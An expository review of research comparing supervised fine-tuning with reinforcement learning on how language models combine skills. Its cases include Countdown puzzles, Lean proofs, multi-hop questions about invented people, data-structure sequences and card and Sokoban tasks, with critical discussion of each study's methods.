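The SFT and RL runs used the same starting model, puzzle pool, batch size, response length limit and peak learning rate, but differed in how much text they trained on and what reasoning it contained. GRPO learned from at least four rollouts per puzzle, including whatever reasoning the model had written, while SFT got a single expression. The random attempts did not demonstrate any way of searching, and the team deliberately kept them free of useful hints. The shared learning rate of 0.000001 suits GRPO but is a twentieth of what Yuan's team used for RFT, so the SFT models may also have been undertrained. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about SFT on good worked solutions. An early version of the paper presented the gap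 as evidence that exploration beats imitation, but the revised version gives the accuracies only for reference.

Its more interesting finding is that, on four-number puzzles, the SFT model trained on answers alone mastered right-heavy patterns first and balanced ones last, the reverse of the order under RL. This result comes from a single run, and the order appeared only after the team lowered the threshold for mastery from 80% precision to 50%. On five-number puzzles, however, the SFT model's coverage followed the same order as RL, with balanced patterns ahead.

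Park and colleagues conclude that the order of difficulty comes from RL, not the dataset. This is a reasonable inference, but it makes the lookahead explanation harder to accept. The SFT model also writes from left to right, and without a chain of thought it cannot work out the bracket beforehand. If committing to an operator early were the main obstacle, this model should have struggled most with right-heavy patterns. The cause may instead be how the RL models search, for example which expressions they try first and so get rewarded for early on.

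### Shapes of formal proofs

The team looked for a similar preference in proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. Many Lean proofs begin by splitting the goal in two, such as the two directions of an "if and only if" statement. The team counted the proof steps spent on each half and classified each proof as left-heavy, balanced or right-heavy.

In the SFT data for the prover Goedel-Prover-V2, 58% of such proofs were balanced and 31% were right-heavy. A half counted as heavy if it took at least two thirds of the steps. When the finished prover, which had also gone through RL, proved theorems from the same data, 65% of its proofs were balanced and 25% were right-heavy. For theorems from Lean's main mathematics library, the figures were 77% and 9%, although the team had chosen these theorems so that about a third of the library's own proofs were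 right-heavy.

This resembles the Countdown result, but it does not isolate the effect of RL. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran several rounds of SFT followed by RL, then averaged the trained model's weights with an earlier model's to restore some lost variety. Any of these steps could have changed the shapes of the proofs. The lookahead explanation also fits Lean proofs less well, because the form of the theorem usually determines the split, and the prover can then work on each half in turn.

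## Questions that combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt

The tasks so far have all been calculations, and a model that knows an operation can apply it to any input. But a model can't calculate a person's phone number, so it must either have memorised the number in training or find it in the prompt. Many practical questions need both sources, for example when an assistant reads a company's documents and fills in the background from memory. *From Atomic to Composite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) compared SFT and RL on such questions. The models did best on unfamiliar questions when SFT first taught them to recall facts and to read facts from the prompt as separate skills, and RL then trained them on questions that needed both.

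Language models often have difficulty combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt. An earlier study with the same lead author, *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), found that a passage in the prompt can make models much worse at using facts they have memorised.

### Invented people and three kinds of question

Cheng's team used invented people because nobody can be sure which real facts a model learned in pretraining. They generated 10,000 biographies of people linked by 39 relations such as boss, roommate and spouse. Each question follows a path of relations, or hops, from one person to the answer, and the worked solution states one fact per sentence.

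Memory questions come with no passage, so the model needs to have memorised every fact required to answer them. One question in the dataset asks for the phone number of the boss of Justin Martinez's roommate. In the worked solution, Martinez's roommate is Carl Jarvis, Jarvis's boss is Frederick Juarez, and Juarez's number is 6548113713.

Reading questions include a passage that contains every fact needed to answer them. For instance, the biography of Allison Hill mentions a pet named Whiskers and a boss named Lindsey Johnson. A model with this biography in its prompt can name Hill's pet without knowing anything about her beforehand.

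Composite questions supply only some of the facts needed to answer them. Raj, Pamu and Pathak's *Unveiling the Synthesis Circuit*, a student replication of the study, gives an example in which the model is told that Tyler Carter works under Taylor Jackson and asked for the classmate of Carter's boss. The model has to identify the boss as Jackson from the prompt, then recall Jackson's classmate from memory. Jackson is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two hops.

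### What is new in the test questions

The test questions have three levels of novelty, based on their relations. The people matter less because a prompt can always introduce someone new. At the easiest level, the path of relations appeared in the training questions. At the next level, the path is new but every relation in it is familiar. At the hardest level, which the team calls zero-shot, at least one relation is absent from the training questions.

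Suppose the training questions ask for the spouse of someone's boss and the classmate of someone's roommate. A question about the spouse of someone's roommate then combines two familiar relations in a new way. If no training question asks about hobbies, a question about the hobby of someone's boss contains a new relation. Only questions like the one about the roommate's spouse test unseen composition in the sense used for the string functions.

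The team first fine-tuned models on one kind of question at a time and tested them on the same kind:

| Kind of question | Familiar paths | New combinations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 94% | 82% | 4% |
| Reading | 99% | 96% | 70% |
| Composite | 90% | 77% | 8% |

Cheng and colleagues call the result in the bottom row the "SFT Generalization Paradox". Training directly on the target task gives high scores on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones. The abstract of *From Atomic to Composite* reports a fall from 90% to 18%, while the 8% figure comes from a table in an appendix. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but both are very low.

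The paradox arises mostly with new relations. SFT lost only 14 percentage points on new combinations of familiar relations, so it taught a fair amount of composition in that narrower sense. Accuracy fell even more steeply on memory questions than on composite ones, though memory questions involve no reading. The team guarantees that the model has access to every fact it needs, so the biographies presumably include the held-out relations, and only the questions about them are missing. Memorising a fact as part of a biography evidently doesn't ensure that a model can produce it when asked.

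### Single skills first, then reinforcement learning

The main experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for RL on composite questions. One model began with SFT on composite questions, and the other with SFT on only memory and reading questions. The table gives accuracy on composite questions for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Familiar paths | New combinations | New relations |
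|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on single skills | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| SFT on composite questions | 72% | 60% | 26% |
| SFT on composite questions, then RL | 79% | 67% | 33% |
| SFT on single skills, then RL | 82% | 67% | 51% |

The model that learned the skills separately started far behind on familiar paths and new combinations. RL closed those gaps and put it well ahead on new relations, where it averaged 48.8% over three training runs, against 31.5% for the model that began with composite questions. The confidence intervals did not overlap. On new combinations, the two models averaged 66.3% and 67.5% respectively, a difference well within the noise.

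Llama-3.2-1B also did better on new relations when it learned the skills separately (37% against 17%), but on new combinations, starting with composite questions was better by 13 points. Learning the skills separately therefore helped with new relations, but not reliably with new combinations.

Some of the success on new relations probably came from easier questions. A composite question belongs to this level if any one of its relations is new, and the model may read that relation in the prompt. Fine-tuned models scored 70% on reading questions with new relations but only 4% on memory questions. Splitting the 51% by where the new relation appears would show whether RL helped models recall such facts or mainly helped them read.

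To compare RL with SFT directly, the team trained the single-skill model further on the same 12,800 composite questions with each method. SFT did best on familiar paths, but RL was more than twice as accurate as SFT on new relations. RL on more single-skill questions hardly changed accuracy on composite ones, much as RL on single string functions had barely improved accuracy on nested ones.

SFT did much better when the team mixed all three kinds of question from the beginning. It reached 80% on familiar paths, 63% on new combinations and 43% on new relations, compared with 73%, 61% and 51% for single-skill SFT followed by RL on the 12,800 questions. Cheng and colleagues accept that SFT can generalise with a careful mixture, but argue that composite examples covering both skills are hard to collect in realistic settings and that RL needed less than a tenth of the available ones. This is a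 reasonable case for RL's efficiency, but RL led by only 8 points on new relations, the hardest level. SFT in stages may struggle partly because the model forgets the separate skills when it moves on to composite questions, while the mixture keeps all of them in training.

The team also presents results by number of hops as evidence of extrapolation to longer chains. On five-hop questions with new relations, the model that learned single skills first scored 30%, and the other scored 15%. However, about 5% of the training questions had five hops, so this result measures performance on a rare length rather than extrapolation to longer ones. The lead was larger on two-hop questions (60% against 25%), the most common length in training.

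### Did the model memorise shortcuts?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the paradox to rote memorisation. They argue that a model trained on composite questions learns shortcuts along the familiar paths instead of the general procedure of reading a name in the prompt and then retrieving a fact about that person.

Their evidence is indirect, because either memorisation or an inability to recall new relations would lower accuracy. An analysis of errors helps to separate these explanations. The team took questions that a model got wrong both before and after RL and located the first mistake in each written solution. For the model trained on composite questions, 90% of first mistakes concerned a fact from the prompt, and 62% of its errors came at the first hop. Poor recall would not cause mistakes about facts in the prompt. A model could make them by following a familiar path whatever the prompt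 contains, or by reading the prompt badly.

SFT on single skills changed the models' internal activity in clearly different directions for memory questions and reading questions, while composite SFT changed it in much the same way for all three kinds of question. This suggests that the composite-trained model did not separate the two skills, but it doesn't show what shortcut, if any, the model used.

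Other researchers have defined and observed shortcuts more precisely in models that answer without writing out any steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes shortcuts that come from words often appearing together in training data. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct reasoning is that she was born in 1984 and the United States hosted the Games that year, but a model could give the same answer just because Johansson is American. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), removing direct shortcuts of this kind cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

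*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) observes a shortcut inside a model with the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's activity into the words the model would predict at that point. Early in training, the final answer became probable before the model had clearly formed the bridge entity, so the model could not have used the bridge entity to find the answer. Later in training, the bridge entity emerged by layer 5 and the answer's probability began to rise at layer 6.

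Cheng's models write out their steps, so a shortcut would have to be a habit in those steps, such as continuing with the relation that usually comes next. One test would be to change a fact in the prompt, such as Tyler Carter's boss, and check whether the rest of the solution changes accordingly.

In their replication, Raj and colleagues looked for direct evidence of shortcuts. They copied activity, one component at a time, from the model trained on single skills and then with RL into the model trained on composite questions, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the second model's predictions. The important differences were in layers 20 to 27. However, they measured this at the end of the prompt, where the correct answer was almost never either model's top prediction. This is expected, because the models had learned to write a chain of facts before answering. The experiment locates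 some differences between the two models, but it does not establish that one of them uses shortcuts.

The replication also failed to reproduce RL's main advantage. After RL on 36,000 composite questions, the model scored between 29% and 31% on new relations, compared with 29% for SFT on about 181,000. Its model started out weaker than Cheng's, with about 13% accuracy on composite questions overall before RL, so poorer mastery of the single skills might explain the difference. This is a student project, but its result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the advantage.

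### How strict the condition is

Cheng and colleagues argue that RL can combine skills only if the model has already mastered each of them, which they call a "strict prerequisite". They tested this by running the same RL, on the same 12,800 composite questions, on models prepared in different ways. One model had learned both single skills, memory and reading. Others had SFT on only memory questions or only reading questions. The rest had SFT on 10% or 20% of the composite questions, which gave them about the same starting accuracy as the model with both skills.

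After RL, the model with both skills nearly doubled its accuracy at every level of novelty. Models with only one skill did not generalise much, and those trained on 10% or 20% of the composite questions gained almost nothing. The last result is the most informative because RL had about as many correct answers to reward in these models as in the model with both skills, so the difference in gains points to preparation rather than early success.

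A lack of variety in the sampled solutions does not seem to explain this. In a related comparison, the team measured the uncertainty of models' next-token predictions. Before RL, it was nearly equal for a model trained on 30% of the composite questions (7.2 on the team's scale) and one trained on single skills (7.1). RL reduced it to 6.1 in the first model and to 2.9 in the second.

The results for models trained on one skill are less surprising. A model trained only on reading has probably never seen the facts it needs to recall, and because the people are invented, it can't have learned them in pretraining. A model that has to use a string function missing from its SFT data has the same problem. The reading-only model's failure is evidence that RL cannot supply missing facts, which is a weaker claim than that RL cannot combine half-learned skills.

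"Strict" also overstates the team's findings. The models with one skill gained more from RL than those trained on composite questions, but composite SFT followed by RL still improved by 7 points at every level in the main table, and in Llama it raised accuracy on new combinations from 41% to 72%. The team also tried starting RL from different points in the SFT stage. Results were poor from a training loss of 0.44, much better from 0.16 and best from about 0.05. Continuing SFT until the loss was about 0.0004 neither helped nor hurt. The model evidently has to know the skills fairly well, but the benefit levels off before it has memorised its training data.

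### When one of the parts is a memory

After RL, the errors of the model trained on single skills shifted from reading the prompt to recalling memorised facts. Before RL, 86% of its first mistakes concerned a fact in the prompt, and they came on average less than a fifth of the way along the path. After RL, 70% concerned a memorised fact, and they came about 72% of the way along. The model had become better at getting from the prompt to the right person, but then often failed to recall the last fact. The string experiments showed a similar shift, from mistakes in handling the nesting to mistakes inside single functions.

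Cheng and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL. For the model trained on single skills, the gap was still wide at 512 attempts, while for the model trained on composite questions it had closed by 32. They conclude that RL created a new ability in the first model and only amplified an existing one in the second. As with the string functions, a gap at a few hundred attempts does not settle whether the ability was new.

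Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied RL to recall alone. They trained models to answer factual questions immediately, with no written steps, and tested them on facts that the RL questions did not cover. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 21% to 34%. With 256 attempts, however, the original models could usually produce the same facts, so RL had mainly made stored facts easier to retrieve. Together with Cheng's results, this suggests that RL on composite questions both makes recall easier and teaches the model when to switch from using the prompt to recalling facts.

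Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated recalling facts from storing them in another way. They trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on unrelated facts that were common in pretraining data but that it had failed to recall. RL raised accuracy on these from 0 to 10.1%, while SFT on the same questions reached only 0.96%. RFT that sampled afresh from the current model reached 9.6%, statistically indistinguishable from RL, so penalising wrong answers added little. But in Yang's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, RFT with repeated sampling reached only 27%, against 34% for RL. Both studies found that learning from the model's own fresh answers worked better than imitating supplied ones, but their results differ on how much learning from failures helps.

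None of this helps if the model hasn't memorised the fact. On SimpleQA, a set of very difficult factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.2% before Yang's RL and 3.9% afterwards, and the other methods did no better.

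## Data-structure operations: why single-step training does not teach long sequences

In the experiments on string functions and on facts, RL on single skills did little to help models combine them. He et al. tested this on data structures, which are ways of storing data in a program, such as lists and trees. They trained copies of a model with RL on either single operations or sequences of operations, then tested each copy on both. Training on sequences improved performance on both, while training on single operations hardly improved performance on sequences.

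### One operation and six in a row

A typical single-operation problem gives the array [1, 2, 3] and asks for the result of inserting 4 at position 2. Positions count from 0, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence problem, the model has to carry each result forward. One such problem starts from [94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48] and lists six operations:

| Operation | Array afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete position 4 | 94, 89, 79, 60, 48 |
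| Delete position 4 | 94, 89, 79, 60 |
| Insert 33 at position 1 | 94, 33, 89, 79, 60 |
| Insert 26 at position 4 | 94, 33, 89, 79, 26, 60 |
| Delete position 3 | 94, 33, 89, 26, 60 |
| Delete position 0 | 33, 89, 26, 60 |

The prompt contains only the left-hand column, and the reward depends only on the last array. If a model counted positions from 1 in the first step, it would delete 60 instead of 41. Even if it did everything else correctly, it would finish with 33, 89, 26, 41 and get no reward.

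The other problems use binary search trees, hash maps, heaps and counting Bloom filters (arrays of counters that record roughly which items are in a set). Length means the initial size of the structure in single-operation problems, and both the initial size and the number of operations in sequence problems. When a sequence mixes insertions and deletions, 70% of operations are insertions, so the structures tend to grow. A model that writes out the array after every operation would write about 120 numbers at length 10 and about 1,090 at length 30, roughly nine times as many for three times the length.

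### Chains and branches

He's team represents each problem as a graph in which the nodes are operations and the arrows show which earlier results each operation needs. This gives three levels of difficulty:

- One skill repeated: a chain of insertions, where the challenge is to stay correct for many steps.
- Several skills alternating: a chain of insertions and deletions in random order, where the model also has to switch between skills.
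- Branches that later merge: separate lines of work whose results the model has to combine.

The third-level task is to build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits an array in half and stores a summary of every piece. Each summary has four numbers, which are the sum of the piece, the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers starting at its left edge, the largest for a run ending at its right edge, and the largest for a run anywhere inside it. For the array 2, −3, 4, 1, the left half's summary is (−1, 2, −1, 2) and the right half's is (5, 5, 5, 5). To find the largest sum of any run in the whole array, the model compares the largest in the left half (2), the largest in the right half (5) and the largest that crosses the middle (−1 + 5 = 4). This requires going back to the left summary, which the model wrote before it started on the right half.

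### Training on operations and training on sequences

The team trained the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems of lengths 5 to 10, tested it on lengths up to 30, and averaged the results over three runs. Training on single operations and training on sequences used the same number of updates.

| Level | Sequences, after RL on single operations | Sequences, after RL on sequences | Single operations |
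|---|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated | Marginal gain | Clear gain | Both kinds of training help |
| Several skills alternating | Little or no gain | Clear gain | Both kinds of training do about equally well |
| Branches that merge | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | Much better, but falls steeply with length | Near ceiling even without RL |

OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same asymmetry on alternating insertions and deletions, the only level at which the team tested them.

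The model trained on sequences got more practice, performing about seven times as many operations per problem, because each training sequence contains 5 to 10 operations. The extra practice could account for some of its improvement on single operations. It is less likely to explain the gap on sequences, because the two models were about equally good at single operations at the second level.

Two of the results are also less surprising because the untrained model already got nearly every single operation right on the branching task. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when every rollout succeeds. The team sampled five rollouts per question, and if a model gets an operation right 98% of the time, all five succeed on about 90% of questions. The model therefore had little to learn from training on these operations.

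He and colleagues also conclude from the steep fall on segment trees that combining distant results is harder than staying correct over a long chain or switching skills. But segment trees take more steps, which could explain some of the fall. By their breakdown into skills, an array of n numbers takes n − 1 splits, n leaf summaries, n − 1 merges and 2n − 1 steps that assemble a node, or 5n − 3 steps in total. That is 147 steps for an array of 30 numbers, against 30 for a chain of length 30.

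### New shapes and new skills

The benefit of training on composed tasks held under some changes in the data. The trained model still beat the original on binary search trees that were more lopsided or more balanced than those in training, with the largest gain on balanced trees. It also still beat the original on a task in which the model links two numbers if they differ by more than a threshold. The gain was smaller when the team raised the threshold from 30, the value used in training, to 50, which produces fewer links.

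Tasks that needed a new skill improved much less. Training on ordinary search trees gave a small gain on KD-trees, which store points in two dimensions and require the model to split the points along one of them. Training directly on KD-trees gave a much larger gain. Improvement was also modest when the same tree problem was presented as a story about patients booking clinic appointments. This agrees with Kong's finding that RL taught string functions poorly if SFT had never introduced them.

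### Supervised fine-tuning on correct traces

On alternating insertions and deletions, the team also compared RL with SFT. They wrote a template for each operation and filled it in by program, so every training solution was correct and showed the full structure after each step. SFT did well at the trained lengths and fell sharply on longer problems, while RL held up better. The problems came from the same generator, but the training budgets differed:

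| | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | The model's own | Templates filled with correct values |
| Updates | 30 | 300 |
| Data per update | 128 problems, 5 solutions each | 32 solutions |
| Total solutions | 19,200 | 9,600 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

SFT was probably not undertrained, since it had ten times as many updates at twice the learning rate and did well at the trained lengths. It may have been overtrained, fitting the template so closely that the model lost more general habits. Results from earlier SFT checkpoints would help settle this.

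The template may also have been poorly suited to long problems. For a deletion at position 3, it gives the number at that position and the new array, but it doesn't number the positions. The model has to count to the right place without writing anything down, just as the implicit arithmetic solutions left half of each calculation unwritten. Training arrays could have at most 20 numbers, while a test problem of length 30 starts with 30. A model trained with RL can number the positions or recheck a result, and the prompt encourages it to cross-check its work, which the template never does. In preliminary tests, the team found that forcing models to report intermediate states in a fixed format lowered accuracy, possibly because it interfered with self-correction.

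This is evidence against one kind of SFT data, but a poor basis for a general claim about SFT and length. In the arithmetic task, SFT on explicit steps let models solve chains of 96 operations, although each step passed on one small number instead of a growing list.

### Accumulated errors and unfamiliar states

The team gives two reasons for the asymmetry. One is that errors compound. If errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step gives 74% accuracy over 30 steps, and 95% per step gives 21%.

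The other part is coverage. A sequence leads the model to situations that single-operation training may rarely include. Call the operation and the input it acts on a context, such as deleting 2 from a particular tree. Let q(c) be the share of context c in the single-operation training problems, and ε the model's error rate on those problems. He and colleagues prove that, for a sequence of T steps,

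Pr(wrong final answer) ≤ C · ε, where C = max over c of V(c) / q(c)

and V(c) is the expected number of times that the model meets c during the sequence, provided it has made no mistake so far. C is at least T, and it equals T only if the training problems contain each context exactly as often as the sequences do. Otherwise it is larger.

Suppose that awkward cases, such as operations at the end of a list, make up 1% of single-operation problems but 10% of the steps in sequences. A model that handles every ordinary case correctly but gets half of the awkward ones wrong would score 99.5% on single operations and fail on 5% of the steps in sequences. If its errors were independent, it would complete only 21% of 30-step sequences, compared with 86% if its error rate were the same as on single operations.

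An even simpler case proves that some dependence on length is unavoidable. A model must insert the numbers 1 to T into an empty list in order, and it does every insertion correctly except the last. Its error rate on single insertions is 1/T, or about 3% for T = 30, but it fails every sequence.

The bound fails for problems with branches. When two branches are ready, the model has to choose which to work on, and a single-operation problem never contains such a choice. q(c) is therefore zero in these contexts, so even perfect accuracy on single operations does not guarantee any accuracy on the choice between branches.

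Coverage explains the asymmetry much better than compounding does, because compounding magnifies improvements as well as errors. If RL on single operations raised accuracy per step from 95% to 97%, success over 30 steps would rise from 21% to 40%. The model trained on single operations improved at them but barely improved on sequences, so the improvement evidently did not carry over to steps within a sequence.

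The theory also leaves out a likely cause of failure on long sequences, because it assumes that a model is as likely to get an operation wrong by itself as in the middle of a sequence. Yuan's models did not fit this assumption because they answered after one function, and RL on single data-structure operations could encourage the same habit.

In the opposite direction, the first step of a sequence is itself a single operation, so if a mistake there ruins the answer, the model must get at least as many sequences wrong as first steps. This assumption is slightly too strong for tasks with deletions. In the six-step example, a model that miscopied 94 as 95 in the first step would still get the right answer, because the last operation deletes that number.

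### What the imitation literature says about long tasks

Robotics researchers met a similar problem much earlier with behaviour cloning, which trains a learner on an expert's recorded actions. SFT is the same method applied to text. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. An early mistake can put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it may get every later step wrong.

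*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives an example, taken from earlier work on sequence prediction, of how quickly this can happen. Its formula corresponds to a chain in which each output has two possible values and depends on the previous one, so an error makes every later output wrong until another error reverses it. With a 1% error rate per step, the learner makes about 3.9 mistakes over 30 steps, compared with 0.3 if it always received the correct previous output, and about 12.8 over 60 steps.

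The quadratic growth applies to the number of wrong steps. When only the final answer is scored, as in the data-structure problems, the chance of failure grows at most in proportion to T if training covers the right situations.

Ross and colleagues reduced the growth by training the learner on situations that its own actions lead to. Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds these answers to the data and trains again. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε now measures errors in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the later cost. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

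Like DAgger, RL trains the model on states that its own rollouts reach, including states that follow a mistake. But RL has no expert to supply the right next step, only a reward at the end, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply.

More recent theory suggests that behaviour cloning's error need not grow quadratically with T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour, the error bound grows only linearly with T. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the bound does not grow with T at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks needed no more demonstrations. Results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

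These guarantees cover tasks of the same length as the demonstrations. He et al. trained on lengths up to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30, which takes the model outside the demonstrated situations even if it makes no mistakes. The unfamiliar lengths would therefore be enough to explain why SFT's performance fell on longer problems, without the older quadratic result.

### Cutting long sequences into blocks

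Training on short problems can still prepare a model for long sequences. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, analyse tasks in which the same unknown rule updates a state at every step. The array problems fit this description, with the array as the state and the next operation as the input. Any stretch of a long problem is then a shorter problem with a different starting state. A model that can handle a block of steps can therefore solve the whole problem if a program calls it repeatedly, starting each block from the previous answer.

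Errors add up across blocks. To solve a problem of L blocks with at most a 25% chance of error, the model must get each block wrong at most 1/(4L) of the time. For 10,000 steps in blocks of 100, that means an error rate of 0.25% per block. Training a single model to this accuracy in the ordinary way uses up what was saved by shortening the problems. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this with boosting, which trains several mediocre models, each concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote.

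In the setting modelled on SFT, the learner can ask for the correct state at any step of any problem, and each answer counts as one unit of supervision. Labelling every step of each training problem requires supervision proportional to T, and so does learning from final states alone. One round of splitting and boosting reduces this to roughly √T. With T = 10,000 and blocks of 100, the requirement falls from about 10,000 units to about 200, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the rule.

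Splitting the blocks repeatedly lowers the growth to 2 raised to about √(log T), which is slower than any power of T. For T = 65,536, the blocks would shrink from 65,536 steps to 4,096, 256, 16 and finally 1. The saving applies to extremely long sequences, because "about" hides logarithmic factors in the exponent. At T = 65,536, √(log₂ T) and log₂(log₂ T) are both 4, so one such factor would raise the estimate from 2⁴ to 2¹⁶, which is T.

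The setting modelled on RL starts with a model that often solves short blocks but almost never a whole problem. Suppose it gets a block of 10 steps right half the time. It would then solve 100 steps in one go about once in 1,000 attempts. If a checker can test the state at the end of each block, the model can retry each block until it succeeds, then start the next from the confirmed state. This takes about 20 short attempts in all. Training on blocks can then start from the confirmed states. The compute needed depends on how often the model solves a block, rather than on its tiny chance of solving a whole problem.

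This looks like the opposite of the data-structure result, where training on short pieces failed, but the setups differ in two ways. Here the blocks come from inside long problems, so they start from states that long problems actually reach, which removes the coverage gap. An outside program also chains the answers together, so the model never has to learn to continue by itself. He's team could separate these causes by training on single operations taken from the middle of sequences. If sequence accuracy improved, coverage would have been the main problem. If it didn't, the models probably failed to learn to keep going.

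The results are theorems about simplified learners, and Rajaraman and colleagues describe two of their assumptions as fairly strong. One is that the next state depends only on the current state and input, whereas a transformer can look back over everything it has written. The other is that the rule and the models are deterministic. The method also needs a checker for intermediate states. A checker is easy to build for an array, where a program can run the first ten operations, but much harder for a mathematical proof or an essay.

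### A pilot with tool calls

He and colleagues also tried a more practical task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. Single-skill problems needed one call, while composed problems needed several, either to the same function, such as looking up the weather in several cities, or to different functions. They trained Qwen3-4B on 300 problems of one kind or the other and rewarded it only if every function name and argument was correct. Again, training on single-call problems did not transfer well to problems that needed several calls, while training on multi-call problems worked for both.

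The pilot tested only 100 problems from each of three categories, so an accuracy near 50% in one category would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The longer requests also differ from the sequences in the rest of the study because their calls are mostly independent. For example, the weather in one city does not depend on the weather in another, so an error in one call doesn't affect the others, and the model doesn't have to carry a state forward. A model trained only on single calls could fail these requests just because it had learned to stop after one. Workflows in which each call uses the result of the previous one would test composition more directly.

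## Card games, Sokoban and map tasks: how much of the gap comes from weak supervised data

He's team gave SFT correct traces, but every trace followed one fixed template, so SFT's poor results on long problems may reflect narrow data as much as the method. The same doubt applies to the best-known comparison of SFT and RL. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. SFT's performance dropped sharply under the new rules and RL's did not, and the title became the slogan for the strong form of the claim that RL generalises further.

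### Changing the rules of a card game

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values, each used once, to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as stated in the prompt, and every hand contained at least one. An ace, a 3, a king and a 6 make 24 as 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 under the training rule. Under the test rule that formula gives 33, so the model needs another, such as (13 − 1) × (6 ÷ 3).

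In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through street views of real cities. Training expressed turns as compass directions such as "north", while the test used relative directions such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version.

The team gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute. The RL algorithm was PPO, which GRPO modifies. The model could try each hand up to five times and got a message after every failure. These are the scores under the changed rules:

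| Task | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Under the original rules, SFT did about as well as RL except on card images, where none of its runs scored above about 30%. The card scores are the share of hands solved, while the navigation scores are the share of single steps that are correct. Neither method scored above 1% on complete routes with images under the new rules.

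Most of the gap comes from SFT making the model worse. In the text card game, SFT and RL ended 11.6 percentage points apart, and SFT's decline from the starting model accounted for 8.1 of those points. RL's gain was small and depended on the number of attempts allowed per hand, rising from about half a point with one attempt to six points with ten.

The collapse in navigation was probably less severe than it looks. In the examples Chu's team prints, a route begins with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step. A model that kept answering "north" when the prompt asked for "left" would fail at the first step and never reach the forward moves, which are the same under both rules.

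The team also tested new images under the old rules. On routes in other cities, RL raised success from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The test had only 18 routes. RL's gain, from 3 successful routes to 14, is still large, but SFT's decline is a difference of one route.

Chu and colleagues' SFT demonstrations paired each prompt with a finished answer and no working, so they tried examples that included mistakes and feedback to see whether better data would help. SFT still failed under the new card rule, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than the data. That conclusion goes too far, because the new examples added variety only in the attempts at an answer. They do not report varying the card rule during SFT or showing the model how to search for a formula.

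### When the instructions never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested both of those remedies in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They suspected that SFT had taught the models to ignore the rule. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can learn to give the right answers without using that sentence.

The team tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The Sokoban training data was 3,981 single moves from solved puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid with one box. In the test, the moves had new names in the prompt, such as "A" for up.

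To check this suspicion, the team gave the models prompts with new rules but scored the answers by the old ones, so only a model that ignored the new rules would pass. On Sokoban, Qwen passed 93% of the time and Llama 90%, close to their scores on ordinary puzzles. On the card game, Llama scored 68%, against 71% on ordinary hands, but Qwen scored 1%, so ignoring the rule cannot explain Qwen's failures on cards.

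The remedy was to vary the instructions during SFT. For Sokoban, each example used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt. For cards, face cards might all count as 8 in one example and as 7, 8 and 9 in another. The table gives success rates under changed rules, with Qwen's score before Llama's.

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as letters | Cards, all face cards count as 7 | Cards, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
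|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% / 0% | 25% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 92% / 89% | 70% / 72% | 7% / 6% |
| SFT on chains of thought | 73% / 32% | 90% / 93% | 86% / 86% |
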